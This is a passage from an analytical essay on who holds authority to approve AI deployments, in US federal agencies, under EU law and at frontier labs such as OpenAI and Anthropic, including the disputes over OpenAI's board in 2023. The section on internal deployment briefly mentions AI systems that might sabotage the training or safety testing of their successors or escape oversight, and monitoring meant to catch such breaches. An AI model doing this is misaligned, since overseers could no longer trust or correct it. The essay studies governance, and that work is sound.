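- The VA filled in the compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, and moved four others back to development or retired them.
- The Department of Energy reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses, including Microsoft's Copilot, as not high-impact.
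- The Environmental Protection Agency reclassified a records system, and its one deployed high-impact use still didn't meet every requirement.
- NASA said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review.
- The departments of Homeland Security, Justice, Commerce, Transportation, and Health and Human Services had posted no update.

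Agencies issued almost no waivers. The Department of Energy had one, for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that it didn't even class as high-impact. Agencies may have found the safeguards manageable, but reclassifying a system is also much easier than waiving a safeguard. A waiver needs the CAIO's decision, supporting evidence and yearly renewal, and it removes only the requirements it names. Reclassification removes all of them, and a more junior official can do it. Some of the reclassifications were probably right, since Copilot is often just an office tool. Still, an organization that strictly controls waivers but lets anyone decide which systems count as risky has weaker control over the more important decision.

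The inventories also leave out a lot. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies don't have to submit one. Other agencies can report common uses, such as drafting documents or generating code, as a group. GAO, Congress's audit office, reported in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the Internal Revenue Service had 126 active AI uses in June 2025. Of these, 65 were left out of the public inventory because they were either too sensitive to publish or exempt as research.

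### A waiver for anything

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) went further in a directive that took effect in September 2026, which lets the department's CAIO waive any of the directive's requirements, including its bans on certain uses, according to *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026). One of those bans covers improper large-scale surveillance and predictions of people's future behavior.

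The CAIO can grant a waiver only if it is consistent with law, regulation and government-wide policy. But Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, points out that the privacy and civil rights offices don't have to review a waiver, that DHS doesn't have to tell Congress or the public about it, and that it never expires. OMB's conditions are much tighter, but they apply to waivers of OMB's own safeguards and wouldn't necessarily cover a waiver of a DHS ban.

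There is a reasonable case for allowing exceptions, because the people who write a ban can't foresee every situation, and a department that can't make exceptions may end up ignoring its rules. The problem is that DHS lets one official make them alone and in private. In the insurer's terms, that official can override both use approval and risk acceptance.

### What auditors found

The VA inspector general's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (June 2026) examined two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, which staff can use with patients' health information. It found that staff had shared 135 prompts for the tools in an internal library, 79 of them clinical. Staff most often asked the tools to draft clinical notes or summarize a patient's care.

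The VA had not classed either tool as high-impact, so the safeguards didn't apply. Its leaders compared the tools to search engines and emphasized that each user was responsible for using them properly. But the department did class Ambient AI Scribe, a specialized tool for writing clinical notes, as high-impact. Staff were using the chat tools for similar work, so whether the safeguards applied to a note could depend on which tool they used to write it.

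A likely cause is that the VA classified software when it should have classified purposes. Simple carelessness is unlikely, because the VA reported more high-impact uses than any other agency.

Authority at the VA was also unclear. Two teams coordinated AI for health care, one in the health administration and one under the department's CAIO, but they had no formal governance relationship. Local offices could develop or buy AI without formal approval. The inspector general didn't measure how many patients were affected, and the VA had no way to identify which notes AI had helped write. The department has since agreed to evaluate the tools as high-impact and monitor the risks, and it accepted in principle a third recommendation about guidance and oversight.

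Other auditors found agencies that had assigned responsibility without providing enough staff to carry it out. In the Defense Department, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer has principal responsibility for AI, including its responsible use. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) recommends that this officer address staffing needs and define roles in the forum where officials settle problems. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions, GAO finds* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office overseeing responsible use had filled only three of its ten authorized positions by February 2026. The department reported 378 AI uses that month.

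The center probably has little of what Aghion and Tirole call real authority, because it has so few people to investigate proposals. The IRS may have a similar problem. According to a report described in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026), the agency has hundreds of AI uses and has not yet assessed the risks of some of them.

### Use that nobody approved

The doctors at the VA were using approved tools for purposes that nobody had separately assessed. Employees can also use tools that their organization hasn't approved at all, which people often call shadow AI. GAO (2026) lists it as a risk in its own AI strategy but doesn't estimate how common it is. Some of Loeb & Loeb's participants said that some tools and uses go unreviewed at their companies, partly because not everyone knows the rules.

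It is still unclear whether strict central approval reduces unapproved AI use or hides it. A strict rule may make some employees stop, but if approval takes months and a chatbot is readily available, others may keep using one secretly.

Surveys can't easily distinguish employees who stop using unapproved AI tools from those who stop admitting it. Suppose 200 employees use such tools, and half of them would admit it in a survey. After the company introduces a strict rule, 40 of them stop, and only a quarter of the remaining 160 would admit it. The number who admit it falls from 100 to 40, so the company sees a 60% drop when actual use fell by only 20%.

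A company could get a better answer by introducing the rule in some divisions before others and comparing how much network traffic each division sends to AI services. This would miss employees who use their own phones, but it would show whether traffic moved to the approved tools or just disappeared. A sudden drop with no rise in approved use would be a bad sign.

The VA case suggests that a company shouldn't rely on supplying an approved tool, either. An approved tool may keep confidential data away from outside chatbots, but it doesn't control what employees use it for.

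### What EU law requires of organizations that use AI

The EU's AI Act applies to private companies as well as public bodies. It calls an organization that uses an AI system a "deployer" and gives deployers specific duties when the system is high-risk. The law lists the main high-risk uses, which include hiring, credit scoring, and setting prices for life and health insurance.

A deployer must follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the system, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system creates a serious risk, it must suspend the system and notify the supplier and the authorities. Employers must inform workers before using a high-risk system in the workplace. Public bodies, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance, must also assess how a system will affect people's fundamental rights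 before they first use it.

The EU AI Act doesn't specify who in the organization should approve a system. But it requires the deployer to assign human oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, so a reviewer whom managers can ignore wouldn't be enough. A deployer takes on the supplier's much heavier duties if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk, which makes approving model changes a legal matter as well as a technical one.

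The Act's bans on certain uses, such as most systems for inferring employees' emotions at work, have applied since February 2, 2025. The high-risk duties were originally set to start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2, 2027 at the latest for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, so organizations should check the current law for their deadline. The insurer's household claims assistant probably isn't on the high-risk list, because the insurance entry covers only risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies. The insurer would still have to decide for itself who may approve an assistant that underpays 12 customers in 2,000.

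## Who holds the authority to deploy a model at frontier labs?

Before the insurer could approve its claims assistant, the supplier had to decide that the underlying model was safe enough to sell. When the supplier is a frontier lab, a company that develops the most capable general-purpose models, that decision can affect hundreds of millions of users, as well as people who never use the model, such as the victims of a weapon it helped someone build.

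OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rules that place the decision to deploy a model at the top of the company. OpenAI's chief executive decides after hearing from a group of advisers. Anthropic's chief executive decides together with a designated officer, and in one type of case the board and an outside trust must also agree. US agencies, by contrast, try to have an official close to the work accept the risk. The labs' rules establish who has formal authority, but someone else may prevail when people disagree.

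### OpenAI's chief executive and advisers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers risks of severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it significantly increases an existing danger, and the "Critical" threshold if it could create a new kind of danger. Models at the High threshold need adequate safeguards before release, and those at the Critical threshold also need them during development.

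At OpenAI, staff first test the model and report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from different parts of the company. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has, staff write a second report on the safeguards, and the group judges whether they reduce the risk enough. It can then recommend release, ask for more tests or recommend stronger safeguards.

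The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision on whether to release the model and whether to accept the remaining risk. The advisory group has only a right to give input, and the chief executive can decide without it. OpenAI says the group can't "filibuster". The chief executive or designee also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, so an adviser who objects too often could lose their seat.

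The group does hold one important decision right, which is to decide whether the framework covers a model when this is unclear. This matters because an organization can escape safeguards by reclassifying its systems as low-risk, as several federal agencies did. An OpenAI executive who wants to release a model shouldn't be able to settle a doubtful case alone, although the power to decide without the group may weaken this protection.

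The advisers also depend on the staff who test the models. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The framework has no rule about whom these staff report to. If they reported to the managers whose models they test, they would have weaker incentives to find problems, as bank regulators have warned about model reviewers.

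### What OpenAI's board committee can do

The Preparedness Framework lets the board's Safety and Security Committee review decisions and demand reports from the chief executive. The board can then reverse a decision or order a different course, but OpenAI doesn't have to wait for the committee before it releases a model. This resembles Aghion and Tirole's intermediate arrangement, except that the consequences of intervening late could be very serious. OpenAI can withdraw a model from its own website, but if it has published the weights, it can't recover the copies.

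The committee gained power in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured as a for-profit company controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The committee is now part of the Foundation's board. Under the terms published by Delaware's attorney general, it can require additional safeguards and can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The Preparedness Framework, by contrast, leaves reversals to the full board.

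A right to halt a release is most useful if its holder knows about the release beforehand. The Preparedness Framework gives the committee "visibility into processes" but doesn't require the chief executive to notify the committee before each launch. The committee can demand information, so it could close this gap by asking for notice of every High or Critical model.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, adds little about who decides. Its section on accepting risk explains how OpenAI compares test results with risk tiers and allows a safety margin, such as treating a model as having crossed a threshold when OpenAI couldn't rule out that it had. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI won't deploy the model without further safeguards. If the risk is acceptable, OpenAI records why and what could make that judgment wrong. The section doesn't name the person who decides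 whether the risk is acceptable.

In its section on allocating responsibility, OpenAI makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with California's law and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for complying with the EU's code of practice. The Irish company's directors oversee the risks for EU purposes. OpenAI refers readers back to the Preparedness Framework for more detail on who approves deployment, so the chief executive apparently keeps the final say.

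OpenAI's two frameworks cover somewhat different risks. The newer one includes incidents that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, a far lower threshold than the Preparedness Framework's definition of severe harm. It also covers harmful manipulation, which the Preparedness Framework leaves to other policies. A model that could contribute to 200 deaths would be a concern under the newer framework, but the published rules on who decides come from the Preparedness Framework, which is meant for much larger disasters. OpenAI probably uses the same process for both.

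Outsiders may know the rule but not who applied it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra was the first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. The announcement attributes the judgment only to "we" and doesn't mention what the Safety Advisory Group recommended, whether the chief executive delegated the decision, or whether the board committee reviewed it.

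### Two signatures at Anthropic, and sometimes four

Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member in charge of carrying out its policy on catastrophic risks. Under that policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Internal experts assess the risks and draft the report, and other staff look for weaknesses in it. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too.

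The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then jointly decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether any plans that depend on it can go ahead. Either could presumably refuse. The officer also approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models between reports. The policy has no procedure for resolving disagreements between the two and doesn't protect the officer from dismissal. An officer who expects to be fired for refusing has much less real authority than the chief executive.

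After approving a report, the two must promptly send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, along with their decisions and the internal criticism. Anthropic (2026) describes the Trust as a check on how it develops and deploys AI. The trustees are independent of the company's managers and investors and own no shares. In most cases Anthropic only has to inform the board and the Trust and doesn't have to wait for their reaction.

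Their approval is required when the case for going ahead depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that a model adds little danger because other companies' models already create the same danger. For example, if a new model could help a novice make a known chemical weapon, but a competitor's model already gives the same help for free, Anthropic might reasonably conclude that a release would change little. But every lab could use this argument to excuse itself by pointing at the others, so it makes sense to have more people check it.

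If a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first confirm that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the competitor. These conditions are demanding, but the chief executive still makes the decision.

A weakness of Anthropic's rule is that the need for outside approval depends on the argument for deploying a model, not on how dangerous the model is. The chief executive and the officer can themselves approve a model that poses a serious risk, as long as they justify the risk by the model's benefits and not by comparing it with other companies' models. The officer also interprets the policy, and so has a say in whether their own decision needs outside approval.

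The Trust can also challenge a decision by demanding an external review of any Risk Report, a power it has had since April 2026. Anthropic needs the Trust's approval when choosing the reviewers. The reviewers can see nearly everything and publish their disagreements, but they can't block a deployment. They receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days, so a normal deployment could easily happen before they finish. Anthropic wants to move toward completing external reviews before the board and the Trust consider a report, but doesn't yet require it.

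An external review is required if a report covers a model that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The chief executive, the officer, the board or the Trust can each trigger this review by declaring that important information was left out. A decision based on marginal risk needs all four to agree, so both rules favor caution.

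### The three decisions compared

Unlike the insurer, the labs mostly combine use approval and risk acceptance. When OpenAI or Anthropic accepts a model's remaining risk, it is usually also deciding to deploy the model.

| Role | Use approval | Risk acceptance | Model change approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises at OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Safety Advisory Group | Safety Advisory Group, if the framework covers the change |
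| Decides at OpenAI | Chief executive or designee | Chief executive or designee | Chief executive or designee, if the framework covers the change |
| Can overrule at OpenAI | The board; its safety committee can halt a release | The board; its safety committee can require more safeguards | The board, for covered changes |
| Assesses at Anthropic | Internal experts | Internal experts, usually with outside comments | Internal experts, for significantly more capable models |
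| Decides at Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two, plus the board and Trust if marginal risk is a major argument | Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant changes |
| Must be told at Anthropic | Board and Trust | Board and Trust | Board and Trust, through later Risk Reports |

A lab can still give use approvals in the insurer's sense, allowing some uses of a model and not others. For example, OpenAI planned to release Astra generally but to limit its most advanced cybersecurity capabilities to a small group of testers at first.

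The rules are least complete for model changes. The Preparedness Framework covers changes such as letting customers fine-tune a model, publishing its weights or adding significant new features, if they could push the model over a threshold that existing safeguards don't address. It also covers small updates that turn out to be unexpectedly capable. But flattery isn't among the risks it tracks, so OpenAI's ordinary release process has to deal with updates like the GPT-4o one, which made the model more flattering.

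For High models, OpenAI also requires a formal process for changes to its systems, and several people must review changes that affect critical infrastructure. Anthropic is more flexible about safeguards. It can depart from those described in a Risk Report, track the change and disclose it later, although it is supposed to try hard to avoid lasting changes that significantly increase the risk. It names no one specifically to approve these departures beforehand.

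Other labs are less specific. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls for a corporate governance body to approve the safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) for a model that reaches one of its critical capability levels. Microsoft's 2025 framework leaves the final decision to the executive officers responsible for its AI governance program, or their delegates, after they receive a written recommendation. Both are closer to OpenAI's arrangement than to a veto by outsiders, since executives or internal bodies decide.

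### Models that only the lab uses

A lab often uses a new model in its own work before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. This internal deployment can be risky even though no customers are involved. An AI system that writes a lab's code could have access to valuable secrets, and Anthropic warns that such a system might sabotage the training or safety testing of its successors. Labs may also give their own staff tools with fewer restrictions than the public versions.

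Anthropic's Risk Reports cover an internal model if it could pose significantly greater risks from sabotage or automated research than the models in earlier reports. They always cover models that carry out large-scale research without human direction. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses much greater risks of these kinds than any it has already analyzed. If it deploys such a model between reports, the next report must explain how Anthropic made the decision and whether that decision still looks reasonable.

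Much of this scrutiny comes after a model is deployed. Thirty days is a long time if hundreds of copies of the model are already running experiments, and the period starts only when Anthropic recognizes the risk. The Responsible Scaling Officer's approval is therefore the main check before deployment, and outsiders can't easily see how strict the officer is.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers agents that staff use only internally if those agents are a substantial advance in capability. It also requires safeguards for Critical models during development. The newer Frontier Governance Framework is narrower and covers internal use only in some cases where a model might escape oversight. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats internal deployment as a separate stage between research and release, with its own alignment tests and close monitoring.

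OpenAI has also given employees well below the chief executive the job of stopping dangerous activity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that alerts the safety, security and research teams to a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. Pausing without proof of a breach is sensible because a short pause usually does much less harm than a serious breach.

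The policy lets these teams pause work but doesn't give them the final decision on whether it resumes, so an executive could restart it the next morning. But the people closest to a problem can react quickly without first persuading the chief executive, who then has to make a deliberate decision to continue.

### The power to rewrite the rules

A limit on the chief executive is weaker if the chief executive can change it. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework and makes a recommendation. Under the usual process, the chief executive then decides, and the board can reverse the decision. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework.

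The people who can propose changes to OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework include the chief information security officer and the general counsel, and OpenAI's lawyers oversee the process. OpenAI presents material changes to the Foundation's safety committee and the Irish company's board "for oversight", and publishes the changes with reasons within 30 days. It doesn't state that either body has to approve them.

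Anthropic more clearly separates who proposes policy changes from who approves them. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The Trust therefore has a decision right over some deployments but only an input right over the policy that grants it. On paper, the board could remove the requirement for the Trust's approval without the Trust's agreement. Directors may hesitate to do this because Anthropic designed the Trust to choose a majority of the board over time, but this protects the Trust's decision right less directly than requiring its agreement would.

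In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy almost completely. Earlier versions had implied that the company would pause development or deployment if it couldn't keep risks at an acceptable level. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped this commitment. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused alone, less careful ones would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It also turned some of its most demanding safeguards into industry-wide recommendations, which it doesn't promise to follow alone.

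Anthropic's old commitment was weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company had reserved the right to lower its safeguards if competitors didn't have similar ones. They were initially rather critical of the rewrite, partly because it makes a release with unacceptable risks more likely, but became more positive because Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to explain its decisions in Risk Reports. They think openly dropping a commitment is better than keeping one the company won't honor.

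The timing of one change is harder to defend. The old policy required Anthropic to make a detailed case about the risks of misaligned models once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't reached this threshold, but said that ruling it out was becoming difficult and more subjective than the company would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the policy and replaced the threshold with a much higher one, a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

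Anthropic had already published a report on the sabotage risks of Claude Opus 4.6 without waiting for the model to cross the threshold, so it hadn't simply avoided the work. Its reasons for the new threshold may also be good. Still, a company isn't strongly bound by a threshold it can move as it approaches. The commitment mostly makes it harder to change course, since the company has to explain itself in public.

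Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. Some changes, such as the Trust's right to demand external reviews, strengthened outside scrutiny. Another narrowed the group of employees entitled to see unredacted Risk Reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 people. Anthropic said that as the company grew, some information had become too sensitive to share so widely. Frequent revision can be reasonable in a fast-moving field, but employees and outsiders have to keep checking which rules apply.

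### What California and the EU require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The framework must describe the company's internal governance practices and how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively internally. If the company materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

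SB 53 makes it harder for a company to ignore its published process, but it doesn't prevent a weak process or specify who should make the deployment decision. A company could comply while giving its chief executive sole authority, provided that it described its practices honestly and followed them.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice goes further. Companies can sign it voluntarily as a way to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Signatories whose models pose systemic risks have to assign responsibility for:

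- overseeing how the company assesses and reduces the risks
- managing the risks
- supporting and monitoring that work
- providing assurance that it is adequate

A company can satisfy the code by giving oversight to a board committee and monitoring to an executive who isn't responsible for research or product development. This is close to Fama and Jensen's separation of proposal from approval, but incomplete, because the code doesn't require giving that executive a veto over releases. The company must decide for itself whether the risk is acceptable, and shouldn't proceed if it isn't.

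OpenAI gives the oversight role to the directors of its Irish subsidiary. This places legal responsibility in the EU, but the directors may have little real authority over a model that employees in California built and tested. OpenAI doesn't name a monitoring executive in the framework, which is only a public summary of what it prepares for the EU. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate compliance framework, so its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary.

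It is also uncertain how far the law protects the labs' voluntary rules. OpenAI's designated framework under California's law is the Frontier Governance Framework, which refers to the Preparedness Framework for details of who decides. If the chief executive bypassed the Safety Advisory Group, a court might have to decide whether this broke the published framework or only an internal policy.

### A final say or an independent veto

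Giving the chief executive the final say keeps responsibility clear. If four people or bodies have to approve a release, each can later blame the others. OpenAI also makes the chief executive or a designee responsible for funding safeguards, so the person who accepts the risk can spend money to reduce it. The chief executive can also weigh factors that a safety committee may not see, such as how much a new model would help defenders against cyberattacks.

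A veto may also fail to protect anyone if a competitor is about to release an equally dangerous model, and it could weaken a relatively careful company. This was essentially Anthropic's argument for dropping its commitment to pause. The argument is weakest for a lab that is clearly ahead, because its delay postpones the danger for everyone. Anthropic accepts this and promises to delay highly capable models as needed if it has a significant lead.

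The case for an independent veto rests mostly on incentives. A chief executive gains money, influence and prestige from a successful launch, while outsiders would bear most of the losses from a catastrophe. This favors approval rules that are too lenient for society. Advisers whom the chief executive appoints can't fully correct this because, like Freddie Mac's risk manager, they can only try to persuade.

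Extra approvals also make more sense when mistakes are extremely harmful. With the earlier example's 90 sound and 10 harmful proposals, and equally accurate reviewers, the results would be:

| Approvals needed | Sound proposals approved | Harmful proposals approved |
|---|---|---|
| Two, as in Anthropic's usual process | 72.9 | 0.4 |
| Four, as when marginal risk is a major argument | 59.0 | 0.016 |

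Requiring the two additional approvals blocks about 13.9 sound proposals and about 0.38 harmful ones. This is worthwhile only if approving a harmful proposal does more than about 36 times as much harm as approving a sound one does good. The requirement would be far too strict for a routine update, but a model that helps someone start a pandemic would easily exceed that ratio.

This calculation assumes that the four judge independently, which is unlikely when they all read the same Risk Report. Trustees who own no shares have less reason to approve a bad release, but this doesn't give them the technical knowledge to recognize one. The Trust's right to demand an external review may therefore be more useful than its right to refuse, if it uses the review before deciding.

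A veto also needs a suitable trigger, and Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could require the board's approval before it deploys any model above a certain capability level. This would be harder to avoid than a rule that depends on which argument the company uses, and it would leave ordinary releases to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. But a board also has to consider the company's commercial interests, so its approval would do more to catch a chief executive's mistakes than to protect outsiders. Protecting outsiders would require giving the veto to a body like the Trust or the OpenAI Foundation's committee, with enough notice to investigate before the launch.

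## Have the labs' arrangements held when a decision was contested?

OpenAI's rules leave the final decision on a release to the chief executive, while Anthropic's usually require the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer to agree. Disputes show more about whether such rules work, because when everyone wants the same thing, the outcome would be the same whoever held the right to decide.

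Most of the publicly known disputes took place at OpenAI in 2022 and 2023, under earlier rules. Much of the evidence comes from a 2026 trial in which Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and now runs a competitor, accused the company of abandoning its mission. Witnesses testified under oath, and lawyers produced memos and text messages from the time. But Musk's side had a strong incentive to portray OpenAI's leaders badly, and the judge accepted an advisory jury's verdict against it and dismissed the claims, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. Those claims concerned OpenAI's mission and its turn toward profit, so the verdict doesn't settle whether anyone skipped a safety review.

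### A test in India without the safety board

Microsoft writes that in 2021 it and OpenAI set up procedures for a joint Deployment Safety Board. They agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release or downstream deployment.

In 2022 Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine on users in India. Some of the results came from an early version of the model that became GPT-4, which OpenAI hadn't yet released. The safety board had the formal right to decide whether the test went ahead, but Microsoft in effect made the decision without the board's review.

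The public learned about the missing review from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher whom Roose (2024) interviewed for The New York Times. Kokotajlo had heard about the test secondhand. He said the safety board learned of it through reports that Bing was acting strangely toward users. By this account, the board then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the new Bing more widely.

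Microsoft at first denied that the test had used any OpenAI model, and the NZ Herald's version of the article contains only this denial. After publication, Microsoft told Roose that more research had shown the test did use one. It confirmed that a small test had run without prior review and said the safety board approved it later. In the quoted statement, Microsoft doesn't say whether the board tried to stop anything.

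Approval after the fact is a weak substitute for approval beforehand. Once people are using a product, refusing approval means withdrawing it, which is more embarrassing and expensive than postponing its release. So the later approval doesn't show whether the board would have agreed to the test if Microsoft had asked first.

The test itself was defensible, because a small test is a sensible way to find problems before a large release, and a safety board that insists on reviewing every test could become as slow as the change advisory boards. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, testified that the model didn't pose a huge risk, but that OpenAI needed to set strong precedents before the technology became more powerful. I think the need for precedents is the right objection. The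 two companies could have exempted small tests in advance, but nothing suggests that they had.

### Who decides that a review isn't necessary?

A separate problem was that OpenAI's directors depended on the chief executive, Sam Altman, to tell them what the safety board had done. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarizes reporting by Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal, reports that Altman didn't tell the directors about the test in India. It also reports that in the winter of 2022 he told them the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one.

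A third incident involved the rule on which models need a review. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided a new model didn't have to go through the safety board. Murati said this was false (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). Futurism's *Under Oath* describes the statement more neutrally, as incorrect. Altman may have misunderstood the lawyers, and Murati's testimony doesn't establish that the model went without a review.

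Musk's lawyer went further and alleged that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that a board couldn't accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Schizer was giving an opinion on facts the lawyer asked him to assume, and Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour, according to the Piedmont Exedra. Altman rejected the testimony about dishonesty in general, and *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) takes its title from his reply.

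Whether Altman lied or made mistakes matters a lot for judging him, but less for judging the arrangement. Directors can't use a review to restrain an executive if they rely mainly on that executive to tell them whether the review took place. They could have asked the safety board to send them its decisions directly, as Toner in effect did when she checked the three enhancements. OpenAI's current rules fix part of this problem by letting the Safety Advisory Group decide whether the Preparedness Framework covers a doubtful case.

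### Five days in November 2023

In November 2023, the directors of OpenAI, then a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit company, used their right to dismiss the chief executive. In *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, Field (2026) uses the trial exhibits to reconstruct much of what followed.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 16 | Four directors sign a document that dismisses Altman and makes Murati interim chief executive |
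| November 19 | The directors announce that they stand by their decision |
| Night of November 19–20 | Murati texts Altman that the directors want another new chief executive in place that night |
| November 20 | Murati texts Microsoft's chief technology officer that the directors are close to resigning |
| November 21 | OpenAI decides to rehire Altman |

The directors had a fair amount of information, though most of it came from two of Altman's colleagues. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and director, sent the others a 52-page memo that drew on screenshots and messages from Murati. Toner testified that the directors acted on a pattern of behavior, including resistance to their oversight, rather than a single event. Tasha McCauley, another director, testified that the directors had little confidence that they could make informed decisions based on what management told them. TechCrunch reports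 that the directors hadn't known about the decision to launch ChatGPT publicly, and lists the India test among the red flags that led to the dismissal.

The directors' decision to dismiss Altman lasted less than a week. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered to hire every OpenAI employee to work under Altman. Murati was the first of more than 750 employees to sign a letter threatening to accept. Sutskever also signed, and later testified that he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed. Most of the directors who had dismissed Altman then left the board.

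OpenAI's directors held the formal right to dismiss the chief executive throughout, and nobody had to break a rule to defeat them. That right is much less useful if the company can't operate afterward. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate gains real authority by knowing more than the superior. OpenAI's staff gained it because they could leave together, and Microsoft gained it because it could hire them.

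The letter doesn't prove that the directors were wrong. OpenAI was arranging for employees to sell some of their shares at the time, so many of them stood to lose money if the company collapsed. They also knew little about the directors' reasons, because the board had said publicly only that Altman had not been "consistently candid". Better-informed employees with no shares to sell might or might not have wanted him back.

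### Bad execution or too little power?

OpenAI partly blames the reversal on how the directors removed Altman. It hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the events and published a summary of the findings. The lawyers concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". They also found that the directors had moved quickly, without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. A committee of the new board then expressed full confidence in Altman.

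In *OpenAI #16*, the blogger thezvi discusses a New Yorker investigation and objects that the lawyers in this review concentrated on narrow questions of possible crime, and that OpenAI never released a full report. The published findings are still useful because they include one in the dismissed directors' favor, namely that they had the authority to do what they did.

Poor execution probably explains some of the outcome. Toner testified that Murati had been "remarkably passive" after the dismissal and hadn't told her team how much her complaints had contributed to it. Murati testified that those complaints were entirely about management. The directors would have been in a much stronger position if they had confirmed beforehand that Murati, their interim chief executive, would defend the decision. WilmerHale thought they should have given advance warning, but that could have let Altman and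 Microsoft organize sooner.

Even a better-prepared board would have faced the same basic problem, because OpenAI needed Microsoft's computing power and money as well as its own researchers. A lab's directors are likely to lose when its staff and largest investor both oppose them, even if the directors explain themselves well. McCauley concluded that governments should regulate advanced AI more strongly, because it is "very suboptimal" for such decisions to come down to one chief executive. That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence from one company, but it is a reasonable response to what McCauley saw.

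The dispute was about who should run OpenAI, so it is only indirect evidence about authority over deployment. It is relevant because the threat of dismissal gives a board's other objections their weight. A chief executive who expects the staff to reverse a dismissal has less reason to heed the directors' objections to a release.

Under OpenAI's present structure, the Foundation's safety committee can halt a single release without dismissing anyone, and employees are less likely to threaten to resign over a delay of a few weeks. But all but one of the Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the for-profit company, according to the New Yorker passage that thezvi quotes. Campbell was also concerned that the directors who joined after Altman's return had less experience with safety than their predecessors, the Piedmont Exedra reports. The committee may be willing to use its power, but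 it is not known to have halted a launch over the chief executive's objection.

### Stricter safeguards without a finding that required them

In May 2025 Anthropic had to decide how to protect its new model, Claude Opus 4. Under its policy at the time, sufficiently dangerous models needed a set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These included stronger protection against misuse and security that could resist sophisticated non-state attackers.

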